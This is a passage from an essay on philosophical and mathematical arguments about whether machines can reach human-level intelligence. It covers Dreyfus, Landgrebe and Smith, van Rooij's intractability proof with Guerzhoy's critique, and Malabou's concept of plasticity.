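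Dreyfus added that the simulation might be physically impossible. He cited a calculation by Hans Bremermann that no computer can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram of its mass. But that limit is far too high to support his claim. A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms. Updating each of them 10¹⁵ times a second, with a thousand bits per update, would take 10⁴⁴ bits a second, one two-thousandth of Bremermann's limit for a single gram. An exact simulation of the brain's quantum mechanics would need far more, but nobody has shown that thinking depends on that level of detail.

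### Papert's reply and the chess game

Dreyfus had first published his criticisms in a 1965 report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and they made him unpopular at MIT. The mathematician Seymour Papert, who worked on AI there, wrote a long and angry reply. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus kept running together:

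- There is some limit to what digital computers can do in principle.
- AI research has stagnated.
- The limit is not far beyond what programs can already do.

Papert thought the first claim was either too vague to assess or trivially true. For example, neither a computer nor a person can draw a round square. Knowing that a limit exists doesn't help researchers unless they also know where it is. The second claim is about the state of the field in a particular decade, and Papert said Dreyfus had relied on old papers. Dreyfus needed the second claim to support the third, so his estimate of where the limit lay depended on how well programs were doing at the time. Papert also objected that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the 1950s, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

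Papert's reply to the racing example is the strongest part of the memo. Dreyfus had objected that a machine that ignores some facts will sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert answered that the same is true of any person who isn't superhumanly quick and well informed. Most bettors would never hear about the jockey's mother, and some who did would think nothing of it. The example shows that the machine would make mistakes, which doesn't prove that it could not match an ordinary bettor. But Papert did not explain how a program could find the relevant facts as often as people do, and researchers who wrote rules by hand never found a general way to do it.

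In his 1965 report, Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and he told how a ten-year-old had beaten an early program. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus complained that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction, but people often say he claimed that a computer could never play chess.

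He was right about that sentence, but the 1965 report also predicted that significant progress in certain activities, including chess, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing example. Greenblatt's program ran on an ordinary digital computer and played respectable tournament chess. By 1972 Dreyfus had put chess in a class of problems that computers could solve in principle but only partly in practice. Programs running on digital computers later beat the best human players.

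### Neural networks and Heideggerian AI

In the 1980s many researchers returned to neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between their units. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* uses strawberries to illustrate how these networks differ from rule-based programs. A rule-based program needs a list of features, such as red, dimpled and roughly conical, that fits every strawberry in every setting, whereas a network learns to recognise strawberries from many examples.

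Dreyfus and his brother Stuart welcomed the change. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they described AI as having had two opposed visions from the start, and thought researchers had been wrong to neglect the one based on the brain. Networks escape the objection to explicit rules, but the brothers raised another problem. Dreyfus repeated it in 1992 in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his book. A network has to generalise from its examples to new cases, and there are always many ways to do so. If every cup in the training pictures stands on a wooden table, a network may learn to recognise wood instead of cups.

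The Dreyfus brothers argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared the human sense of which similarities matter. For this it might need a brain-like structure, and to learn from its own experience it would also need human needs and emotions and a human-like body. Unlike the 1972 argument, this one doesn't depend on a regress, and it allows that a network might do well wherever its trainers supply enough examples. Researchers must train networks to find out how far the networks' generalisations will diverge from human ones.

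By 2007 several researchers had tried to build AI on Heidegger's ideas, and Dreyfus examined their attempts. Rodney Brooks at MIT built insect-like robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting a stored description of the room. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote a program that played a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice. It represented objects by their role in the action, such as a block near enough to kick, but the programmers had chosen the roles beforehand. Dreyfus thought both projects avoided the problem of relevance without solving it.

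Dreyfus had more hope for the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had recorded the brain activity of rabbits as they sniffed. On Freeman's account, when a rabbit smells a carrot, its whole olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that handles smell, settles into a pattern that reflects what such smells have meant to the rabbit before. Each new experience slightly changes all the other patterns, so the rabbit's past is built into how it responds, and it doesn't need to retrieve a stored description of a carrot or search a list of facts.

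Freeman had programmed this model on a digital computer, and Dreyfus raised no objection in principle. He suggested in a note that the model needed a form of reinforcement learning to explain how the rabbit learns to approach and eat the carrot. His remaining objection was practical. For things to matter to a machine as they matter to people, he wrote, the program would need a detailed model of a human body, with human desires, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He thought this had no chance of happening in the real world. His 1972 claim of impossibility had become a forecast about what engineers could manage.

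### Fjelland's revival and Hui's criticism

In *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020), the Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland again made the argument a claim about what is possible in principle. Fjelland agreed that AI had become very good at particular tasks, such as playing the board game Go, but argued that this had brought it little closer to general intelligence. Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot put it into words. They acquire it by growing up in a culture and acting in the world. Computers do neither, so Fjelland concluded that they cannot acquire general intelligence.

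Part of this case is that people learn what causes what by intervening, as a small child does by pushing cups off a table, and that a computer that only looks for patterns in data can't do the same. That is a fair criticism of systems that learn only from recorded data. But a robot that pushes a cup and records the result has intervened, and so has a program that changes code and runs it to see what happens. The claim that computers are not in the world describes how people used most of them, which engineers can change.

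Hui makes a different criticism of Dreyfus. He treats the dispute between Minsky and Dreyfus as one between mechanism and organism. Dreyfus assumed that computers were machines in the old sense, with each part pushing the next in a fixed order, and contrasted them with living beings, which respond as a whole. Hui thinks this contrast no longer holds because modern machines are recursive, meaning that they feed their results back into their own operation.

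In the 2019 e-flux interview *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, Hui said that an unexpected event can wreck an old-fashioned machine, whereas a living organism can absorb it and benefit from it. "So can today's machine learning," Hui added. If that is right, Dreyfus's account of what organisms do may be accurate without distinguishing them from machines. Hui proposes looking for a broader concept of intelligence, partly in the work of the Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan, rather than concluding that AI and human thought are the same.

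### What learned systems have changed

Language models undercut the second step of Dreyfus's argument. Nobody writes rules about playpens into them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model is good at predicting text, and these numbers don't correspond one by one to facts about the world. The computer still follows exact instructions, but these are for multiplying and adding and, like the laws of chemistry, contain nothing about playpens.

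Dreyfus wrote that for a computer "Every bit of data always has the same value." In a language model, the numbers that represent the word "pen" change according to the words around it. He also thought that a computer would have to identify the context before interpreting the words in it. A language model works out both together, by passing a text through many layers and revising its representation of every word at each layer in light of others. Bar-Hillel had claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could tell which kind of pen the toy box was in, but language models now routinely interpret sentences like that.

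During training, each batch of examples also changes a great many of the network's connections slightly, which is the property Freeman found in rabbits and thought computers lacked. A model whose connections stay fixed after training no longer has this property. It can use what it reads during a conversation, but the conversation leaves no lasting trace in the network, whereas a day's experience does leave one in a person.

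The claim that intelligence requires a body has also lost ground. In 1972 Dreyfus thought further progress on machines that take dictation was unlikely, because he believed that recognising speech depended on bodily anticipation. Machines without bodies now take dictation well. A follower of Dreyfus could reply that language models acquire a human sense of what matters from text written by people with bodies and needs. That is probably true, but it means that a machine can acquire much of this sense second-hand, whereas Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the human world was accessible except through human capacities.

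Robots raise the question of the body more directly. In 1972 Dreyfus repeated a rumour that an elaborate mechanical arm Minsky had built by 1965 had still not been programmed even to move. The more freely an arm can move, the harder it is to calculate its movements, and in a game like ping-pong the calculations must be finished before the ball arrives. Dreyfus had already raised the problem of ping-pong in a 1967 article. Papert replied that engineers had routine ways to decide whether a particular arm was fast and precise enough to intercept a ball, and that Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty had nothing to add.

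Learned control also weakens Dreyfus's explanation of the difficulty. He assumed that a programmer would have to work out the geometry of each movement. When a robot learns by trial and error, its control program changes according to which movements succeed. This is close to his own recipe of doing the same thing again, so the second step of his argument is as doubtful for movement as it is for language. A robot may still be unable to learn to move around a house as easily as people do, or to cope with whatever it finds there. But the regress of rules has no bearing on how far training will take it, which only experiments can establish.

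Dreyfus's description of people has held up better than his conclusions about machines. Researchers spent decades trying to write down common sense as facts and rules, but systems that learn from examples have done far better. This suggests he was right that little of human skill consists of explicit rules. His point about needs also survives, because skilled performance doesn't show that winning a bet or dropping a glass matters to the machine. But that point is about the machine's inner life, and it limits performance only if machines without needs make mistakes that people would avoid.

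Philosophers who still defend the argument tend to use it against a more ambitious claim. In *The Myth of AI*, Hanna includes the criticisms that Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle developed among ten arguments against "strong AI". Hanna uses that term for the view that human reason reduces to algorithms, and that digital systems could reproduce everything it does and then surpass it. Success at any single task does not refute Hanna, because people do many other things. But Hanna could give the same reply after every new success, so it is hard to tell what performance would count against the argument. Papert's 1968 complaint about a limit that nobody could locate applies here as well.

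Hui now holds that no machine can be morally autonomous in Immanuel Kant's sense, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*. For Kant, autonomous beings use reason to make the laws they live by, whereas Hui thinks a machine, by definition, only follows rules that come from somebody else. This view fits awkwardly with Hui's earlier remarks about machine learning. According to a July essay in e-flux (2026), the central difficulty in Hui's *Kant Machine* is its concept of a machine. Engineers choose how to train a network, but they do not write the rules it ends up following, and often they cannot state them.

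To extend Dreyfus's limit to learned systems, his defenders would need to add the premise that training cannot produce the ability to pick out what is relevant, however much data and practice a system gets. Dreyfus never proved this, and his regress argument doesn't imply it, because that argument concerns rules that somebody has to state and apply. Some recent critics of AI try to establish the premise with an argument from the mathematics of complex systems.

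## Arguments that a mind can be neither modelled nor learned

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible. By AGI they mean AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They think Dreyfus was right about computers but didn't have the mathematics to show it. They accept that the mind is physical and that the brain obeys the known kinds of law, whereas Penrose looks for new physics.

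### The argument from complex systems

In simplified form, the argument runs:

1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. To write that software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how the brain and nervous system behave.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
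5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

A complex system, in this sense, exchanges energy with its surroundings, reacts differently in different contexts and changes its own make-up over time, so even the list of variables needed to describe it does not stay fixed. A jet engine is complicated but not complex, because engineers can write down equations for how its thousands of parts work together.

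Landgrebe and Smith think that engineers will never match the general intelligence even of "vertebrates such as crows", whatever software they invent. They distinguish things that are impossible with today's technology, things that would break the laws of physics, and things that are impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics", such as a general solution to the halting problem. They put AGI mainly in the last group, though they also compare it to a perpetual motion machine, which would break the laws of physics.

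The comparison with the halting problem makes step 4 look stronger than it is. Turing's proof covers every possible program, whereas Landgrebe and Smith go through the types of model now in use and say they are confident the same arguments will apply to any new types. They add that getting round the obstacle would take a bigger discovery than the differential calculus, that physicists as good as Feynman and Heisenberg thought it would never come, and that no proposal is in sight. These are reasons for pessimism, but they are drawn from the record of mathematics so far. Landgrebe and Smith also say that opponents could use the book's arguments as a guide to the obstacles they need to overcome, which is odd if those obstacles cannot be overcome.

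Step 4 also can be true only if it is read carefully. A later paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), counts all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems, yet astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. The paper allows for this by accepting that partial and approximate models are possible for limited purposes, such as language models, which get most syntax right. But it denies that anyone can model the whole behaviour of a complex system. The argument therefore depends on whether a machine needs such a model.

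### Ergodicity

The 2026 paper locates the trouble in a property called non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if the average of that quantity over one long history equals its average over all possible histories. For a quantity X that varies with time t, this means that

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows,

where E[X] is the average over all the possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it 6,000 times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll it once each. A process is non-ergodic if the average over one history never settles down, or settles on a different value, so that what an observer sees depends on where that history started and what has happened in it.

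Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler repeatedly bets everything on a fair coin. Heads multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The expected result of a round is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent. But over a long run heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

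Two rounds show how both figures can be right. Someone who starts with £100 ends with £225 after two heads, £90 after one of each in either order, and £36 after two tails. The average of the four equally likely results is £110.25, but three of the four are losses. After 100 rounds, the average wealth is about 131 times the stake, while the typical gambler has about half a per cent of the stake left. Only about one gambler in seven is ahead, and a few enormous fortunes account for the average.

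The gamble is non-ergodic, yet the preceding paragraphs model it completely with school mathematics. The round-to-round changes in the logarithm of the gambler's wealth are even ergodic, because each change is either ln 1.5 or ln 0.6, and the changes have the same average over time as over gamblers.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and answer that the simple example "does not generalise to real complex systems". That is fair, since a brain is far more complex than a coin. But their reply implies that non-ergodicity alone cannot make a process impossible to model.

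A non-ergodic process can still be learned. Suppose somebody secretly picks one of two coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands tails nine times in ten, and then tosses it for ever. The process is non-ergodic because heads come up half the time when averaged over both coins, but the share of heads in any one sequence of tosses settles at either 90 or 10 per cent. After twenty tosses, an observer almost certainly knows which coin it is and can predict the next toss with 90 per cent accuracy.

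A process with no recurrent patterns would be impossible to learn, and Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems lack such patterns. But human behaviour does seem to have them. People greet each other, follow grammar, and get hungry at about the same times every day. Without such patterns, they could not understand one another.

### No guarantee for machines or for people

The paper connects this to machine learning through the standard assumption that training examples and later cases come from the same fixed distribution, meaning the same mix of cases in the same proportions. A learning algorithm adjusts a function f to minimise its average error on n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the output f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. Under the usual theory, if the assumption holds, a small error on enough examples implies a small error later. Landgrebe and Smith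 argue that it never holds for human life, because new situations keep arising that were not in any training data, and so good results on past data give "no guarantee as to future performance".

They are right that learning from past experience doesn't guarantee success in new situations, but that doesn't make failure certain. People have no guarantee either, since a brain, like a neural network, has only limited past experience to draw on. Doctors who encountered Covid-19 in early 2020 had never seen the disease, but what they knew about other viruses still helped them, though they also made mistakes.

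Landgrebe and Smith concede most of this near the end of the paper. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But the brain does have preparation, including years of childhood and a nervous system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. More importantly, the brain is on their own account a physical system with no complete mathematical model of its surroundings. It must cope either with a partial model, in which case partial models can be good enough, or without any model, in which case coping doesn't require one. It isn't clear why a machine should be different.

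They answer that a computer can only execute algorithms, and that every algorithm implements a mathematical model. That is true if "model" means a mathematical rule for turning inputs into outputs, which any neural network is. But step 3 is about a model that predicts how a human brain behaves. A program can be a model in the first sense, and behave very intelligently, without being a model of a brain.

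A simulation can produce realistic behaviour without predicting what the real system will do. No weather simulation can predict whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year, because small errors in the starting data grow too fast. A good one can still generate a year of weather that a Londoner would find ordinary. In the same way, a program could hold a conversation without being able to predict what any particular person would have said. Friends also talk without being able to predict each other's next sentence, and nobody concludes that one of them must be less intelligent than the other.

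Step 2 is therefore the weakest, because it says that emulating the human nervous system is the only route to AGI. Landgrebe and Smith reject the alternatives elsewhere in the book, but their definition of AGI requires only that a machine cope with the world about as well as people do. They treat DeepMind's success at Go, where the program found strategies nobody had given it, as a special case that depends on fixed rules and a closed setting. That view was reasonable in 2022, but it means accepting that a machine can outdo people at a task without emulating them, so the remaining dispute is about how many tasks are like that. They also set aside the argument from physics that a computer could simulate a brain particle by particle, because nobody could obtain the necessary equations and measurements.

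A related argument starts from the way organisms find new uses for things. A shoe can serve as a hammer or a doorstop, and no list of its uses could be complete. *A third transition in science?* (2023) concludes that mathematics based on set theory cannot capture what organisms do, that organisms therefore can't be universal Turing machines, and that this rules out general AI. The paper acknowledges that its central claim probably has no formal proof. Its argument also has much the same gap as the argument from complex systems, because a machine does not need a complete list of a shoe's uses to discover another one.

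### What test scores can show

Critics of Landgrebe and Smith most often cite rising scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. Landgrebe and Smith spend much of the 2026 paper on the flaws in these benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software, and the best models reached about 80 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of those problems, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

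Memorised solutions raise a model's score above its real ability, while tests that reject correct work lower it. A later version, SWE-bench Pro, included private code that models were unlikely to have seen, and leading models scored only about 23 per cent when it came out in 2025. As Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, its tasks were also longer and harder, so memorising explains only part of the drop.

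Landgrebe and Smith have a better case against tests that rely on popularity. They cite Goodhart's law, which in its familiar form says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On Chatbot Arena, people see two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result.

They argue that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but they write that it would be "a mistake to conclude that the benchmark evidence vindicates our impossibility thesis". Flaws in the benchmarks don't show that AGI is impossible. They also accept that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent memorising.

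They do make one testable prediction: if testers keep renewing their material and hold it back from training, machines won't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Taken literally, this is already false. Almost every long message that a language model receives is new to it, and when AI systems proved famous conjectures in 2026, no proof existed for them to memorise. A weaker version might survive, in which machines fail only on material deeply unlike anything in training. But testers would have to measure how unlike it is before they see whether the machine fails. Otherwise, they could dismiss every success by saying that the material wasn't new enough.

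### A proof about learning

The complex-systems argument is ultimately a claim about what a machine can learn from past data, and it offers no theorem that settles the matter. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers, believe they have one. In the abstract of *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the work required grows too fast for anybody to finish it. They do not object to the idea that thinking is computation, and they want psychologists to keep using it but stop treating commercial AI systems as models of the mind.

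In one thought experiment, an engineer called Dr Ingenia works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The thought experiment also assumes that human behaviour comes from a computation, so a program that behaves as people do must exist. She only has to find one that fits in her computer's memory.

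She doesn't even have to find a good one. Suppose there are 1,000 possible responses to a situation, and 10 of them are things a person might do. A program that responds at random will be right 1 per cent of the time, and Dr Ingenia succeeds if hers does slightly better. More exactly, if B is the set of possible responses and B_s the set of human ones in situation s, her program A has to satisfy

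Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the length of a situation's description, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Her method need not work every time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

To show that it is intractable, they use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle gives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that, even though the two cases are so far apart, this is at least as hard as the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

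The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and give her method the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were what people did in them.
3. Test the program that comes out on fresh strings. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly none.
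5. So her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

The theorem is that no fast method exists unless fast algorithms that make random choices can solve every problem in NP. Most experts believe they can't, but nobody has proved it, just as nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. "Formally prove" therefore overstates the result, though the theorem also has a more serious problem.

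Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI companies build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it hard enough. They also argue that building the mind one ability at a time won't work, because putting the pieces together would mean solving the intractable problem. Their conclusion that AGI is not inevitable is much more modest than the others and doesn't need the theorem.

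### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out the flaw in step 2 of the proof. Dr Ingenia's method is supposed to learn human behaviour, but the proof assumes that it will also learn strings and labels that may have nothing to do with human behaviour. A method that can do the first may fail at the second, just as a linguist who learns human languages quickly may be bad at breaking codes.

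The appendix to the 2024 paper says that the method must work for any distribution of the data. If that is the definition, the proof holds, but Guerzhoy notes that it then shows only that some patterns are easy to compute and impossible to learn quickly from examples. Computer scientists have known that since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The proof's only restriction on the data is that some program must be able to generate examples quickly, which allows an enormous number of patterns that no human has ever produced.

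To show how much is wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with photographs. The mathematics stays the same if the situations are pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the responses are the labels. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to label these pictures, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

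The mistake is to assume that every problem in a hard class is hard. Deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions is hard in general, but easy when each condition mentions only two variables. Human behaviour may be one of the easier cases because it is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and most strings of letters are not things anyone would say. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, a learner can do well if its assumptions fit the problem. For example, the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs well.

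Complexity theory measures how hard it is for one method to handle a whole family of cases, so the theorem also can't show that a single case, such as learning human behaviour, is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program behaves as people do. A "learning method" that ignored the data and printed that program would solve Dr Ingenia's problem at once. Nobody knows how to write such a method, but it exists if their assumption is true.

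A defender could look for human behaviour that is as hard to learn as the puzzles. People can carry out algorithms with pencil and paper, and some algorithms produce results that look like noise. If a spy encrypts messages with secret random keys, using each only once, no machine can learn to predict the encrypted text. But the spy's closest colleagues can't predict it either, so this is hardly a failure to match human intelligence. Guerzhoy adds that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps as well as the result, and that programs for most of the algorithms people use are probably already available as training data.

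Existing language models also seem to meet the theorem's standard. A model picks each word from tens of thousands, so a random choice would almost never fit, but the model's choice usually does. Van Rooij and colleagues deny that AI systems meet even this standard, and say that success in simple situations cannot scale up. But their theorem describes how the work grows as situations become longer without limit. It doesn't give a length at which learning must fail, so it can't show that the situations people face are beyond that length.

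Even a sound proof that machines can't learn to behave like people would leave open whether they can perform as well as people. The strongest chess programs beat every human player, though they play moves that no human would consider. Van Rooij and colleagues write "human-like or human-level" as if one theorem covered both, but in their formal problem a machine succeeds only by giving responses that a human might give.

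### The exchange since 2024

Guerzhoy's criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the original paper. Van Rooij and Guest kept to their conclusion in another 2026 article, where they again called AI systems decoys. Van Rooij also told Radboud University that researchers "can't rely on AI as if it's a cheat code". This is sensible advice for psychologists even if the theorem implies nothing about human behaviour, because a system can do a task well without doing it the way people do.

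Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the main arguments against language models by the kind of limit they are meant to establish, and finds that many of them are really about learning. These may appear to show that human-level language is beyond computation, or beyond what a neural network could represent, but they support only the claim that a network could not acquire it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human behaviour, though he does not claim to have shown that they can. He thinks that any repair to the attempted proofs would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

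The same paper adds an argument from evolution. People who can talk evolved through a physical process on one planet. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks that anyone who has to choose should be readier to doubt P ≠ NP, and that sceptics who take P ≠ NP for granted may be assuming what they need to prove.

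Evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't contradict the theorem, and one success doesn't show how the amount of work grows in harder cases. Children are a better example because they do learn from samples of what other people say and do, and within a few years they talk and behave like the people around them. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues accept, then children are learning by computation. They may manage it only because they are born with brains that suit the task. If so, a learner with the right starting structure can still acquire human behaviour from a limited number of examples, and the theorem gives no reason to think that engineers couldn't build one.

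## What is meant by the plasticity of intelligence

When children learn to talk, their brains change physically. Some connections between nerve cells grow stronger, and others weaken or disappear. Neuroscientists call this capacity for change plasticity, and some philosophers now apply the word to intelligence. Whether a limit proved for an AI in its present form would still apply after such a change depends on what can change and how much.

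### Taking form and giving form

*What Should We Do with Our Brain?* (Malabou, 2008), first published in French in 2004, traces the word "plasticity" to the Greek *plassein*, to mould. Clay is plastic because it takes a form, and sculpture is a plastic art because it gives one. Malabou adds a third meaning from *plastique*, the French word for plastic explosive, which is that something plastic can also destroy the form it has.

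A plastic material keeps the shape it is given, whereas an elastic one springs back when released. Carved marble, for example, can't become a block again. Malabou also contrasts plasticity with flexibility, which she associates with what employers now want from their staff. A flexible person takes whatever form others impose without shaping anything in return. Plasticity therefore includes some resistance to change, and Malabou says that even in its widest sense it is "not an infinite modifiability".

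Her examples come from the brain. If something harmless keeps touching the sea slug *Aplysia*, the slug pulls in its gills less and less, because its sensory nerve cells release less of the chemical that triggers the movement. A person whose left arm is paralysed by a stroke may slowly recover some movement, and scans show the undamaged side of the brain becoming active when the person tries to move that arm.

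Malabou took the concept from G. W. F. Hegel, the subject of her first book. In the preface to the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel objected to treating the subject of a sentence as a fixed thing to which a writer attaches descriptions. He wanted philosophical writing to be "plastic", so that describing a thing could change the writer's idea of it. Malabou thinks people are plastic too, in that experience and habit shape a person, who then meets the next experience differently. Erkan's review *Morphing Intelligence*, which shares its title with Malabou's later book, traces her contrast between plasticity and flexibility to Hegel as well.

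Malabou's later book *Morphing Intelligence* (2019), first published in French in 2017, extends the idea of plasticity to intelligence, drawing mainly on Jean Piaget and John Dewey. Piaget, a Swiss psychologist, thought that children fit new things into the patterns of action they already have, and alter the patterns when that fails. A baby who can hold a rattle in one hand may try the same grip on a beach ball, drop it, and eventually use both hands. Piaget called the balance between these two tendencies a moving equilibrium. Unlike the growth of the body, the development of intelligence has no set end.

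Dewey, an American philosopher, described intelligence as a method of solving problems. A habit is an old solution. When it stops working, people look at the situation again from several sides and try something else, which may become a new habit. Dewey also counted the choice of ends as part of intelligence, so people may change their minds about what they want.

Malabou concludes that "intelligence has no being" and consists only in its transformations. Taken literally, this is hard to accept, because throughout the book she describes intelligence as adapting, interpreting unclear signs and solving practical problems. If all intelligence does these things, then something about it stays the same. The claim is more plausible if it means that intelligence is not tied to one structure, such as a gene, an IQ score or the layout of the human brain.

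Watkin, in *French Philosophy Today*, raises a similar problem about Malabou's view of human beings. Many philosophers define humans by some special capacity, such as reason. Malabou seems not to, but her plasticity may just be a "meta-capacity", a capacity to change one's capacities. If so, she too defines humans by a fixed capacity.

### Malabou's change of mind about computers

In 2004 Malabou thought that plasticity made the comparison between brains and computers "moot". She took the comparison to assume that thinking is calculating and that a central program directs everything. Following the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, she replied that the brain has no such centre, that it improvises, and that its own activity changes it.

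Malabou was less definite than this suggests. A few pages later she discussed the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described computers as having fixed wiring "but with huge amounts of plasticity thanks to the memory". She did not reject this description. She declined to say whether such a machine existed, but suggested that machines might have plasticity too.

By 2017 Malabou was calling her earlier conclusions "wrongheaded". She had read an article about TrueNorth, an IBM computer chip. An ordinary computer keeps its memory apart from its processor and has to move data between them. TrueNorth combined the two in each of 4,096 small cores, which worked in parallel and could switch off when idle. Together they provided a million artificial neurons and 256 million artificial synapses, the connections between neurons. Malabou decided that the chip did more than imitate a synapse: "It is a synapse."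 She thought that AI had had its own version of the discovery that experience shapes the brain.

But a chip can be laid out like a brain without changing as a brain does. TrueNorth did not learn while it was running; engineers trained a network on other computers and loaded the finished connections onto the chip. Malabou herself quotes the head of the project, Dharmendra Modha, as saying, "We envision augmenting our neurosynaptic cores with synaptic plasticity", which implies that the cores did not yet have it. Her main example of a plastic machine therefore lacked the kind of plasticity that mattered most to her argument.

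Her other main example was a program that rewrites its own code. She relied on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that future machines would be able to read and change their own designs. She reported this as a forecast, though she also wrote that processors able to transform themselves already existed. In *Intelligence, Still Artificial*, Fournier (2018) complained that she seemed to believe too easily in the promises of AI. Yet his review goes further than she did, merging her two examples and describing synaptic chips as already enabling an AI system to reprogram itself.

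Malabou was also impressed by plans to simulate a whole human brain, a goal the neuroscientist Henry Markram expected to reach by 2023. The European project set up to pursue it ended that year without succeeding.

### Whether the reversal needs the chip

Malabou makes a better argument in the same book, one that does not depend on TrueNorth. She takes it from the historian David Bates, who found that several pioneers of computing had wanted machines that could break down and reorganise themselves. One was the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who wrote in the 1940s that a break changes a machine's organisation and so gives it a fresh chance to settle into a new balance. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem took the opposite view, arguing that a child can recover after losing half its brain but a mechanism cannot repair itself.

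Ashby's homeostat, finished in 1948, bears on this dispute. It had four linked units, each with a magnet that could swing from side to side. If a magnet swung too far, a switch changed that unit's connections at random, and this went on until all four magnets settled. Each switch had 25 positions, so there were 25⁴, or 390,625, possible settings. The homeostat couldn't mend a broken part, but it could find another stable arrangement after a disturbance, such as when Ashby reversed one of the connections.

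Machines that learn are also much older than TrueNorth. Around 1960 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the Mark I Perceptron, which learned to tell simple shapes apart. Electric motors turned the dials that set the strength of its connections. Programmers later simulated such networks on ordinary computers, where learning changes numbers in memory but not the wiring, much as Dennett described. Malabou's 2018 postscript to the English edition discusses networks that learn from examples, which are better evidence for her new view than TrueNorth is.

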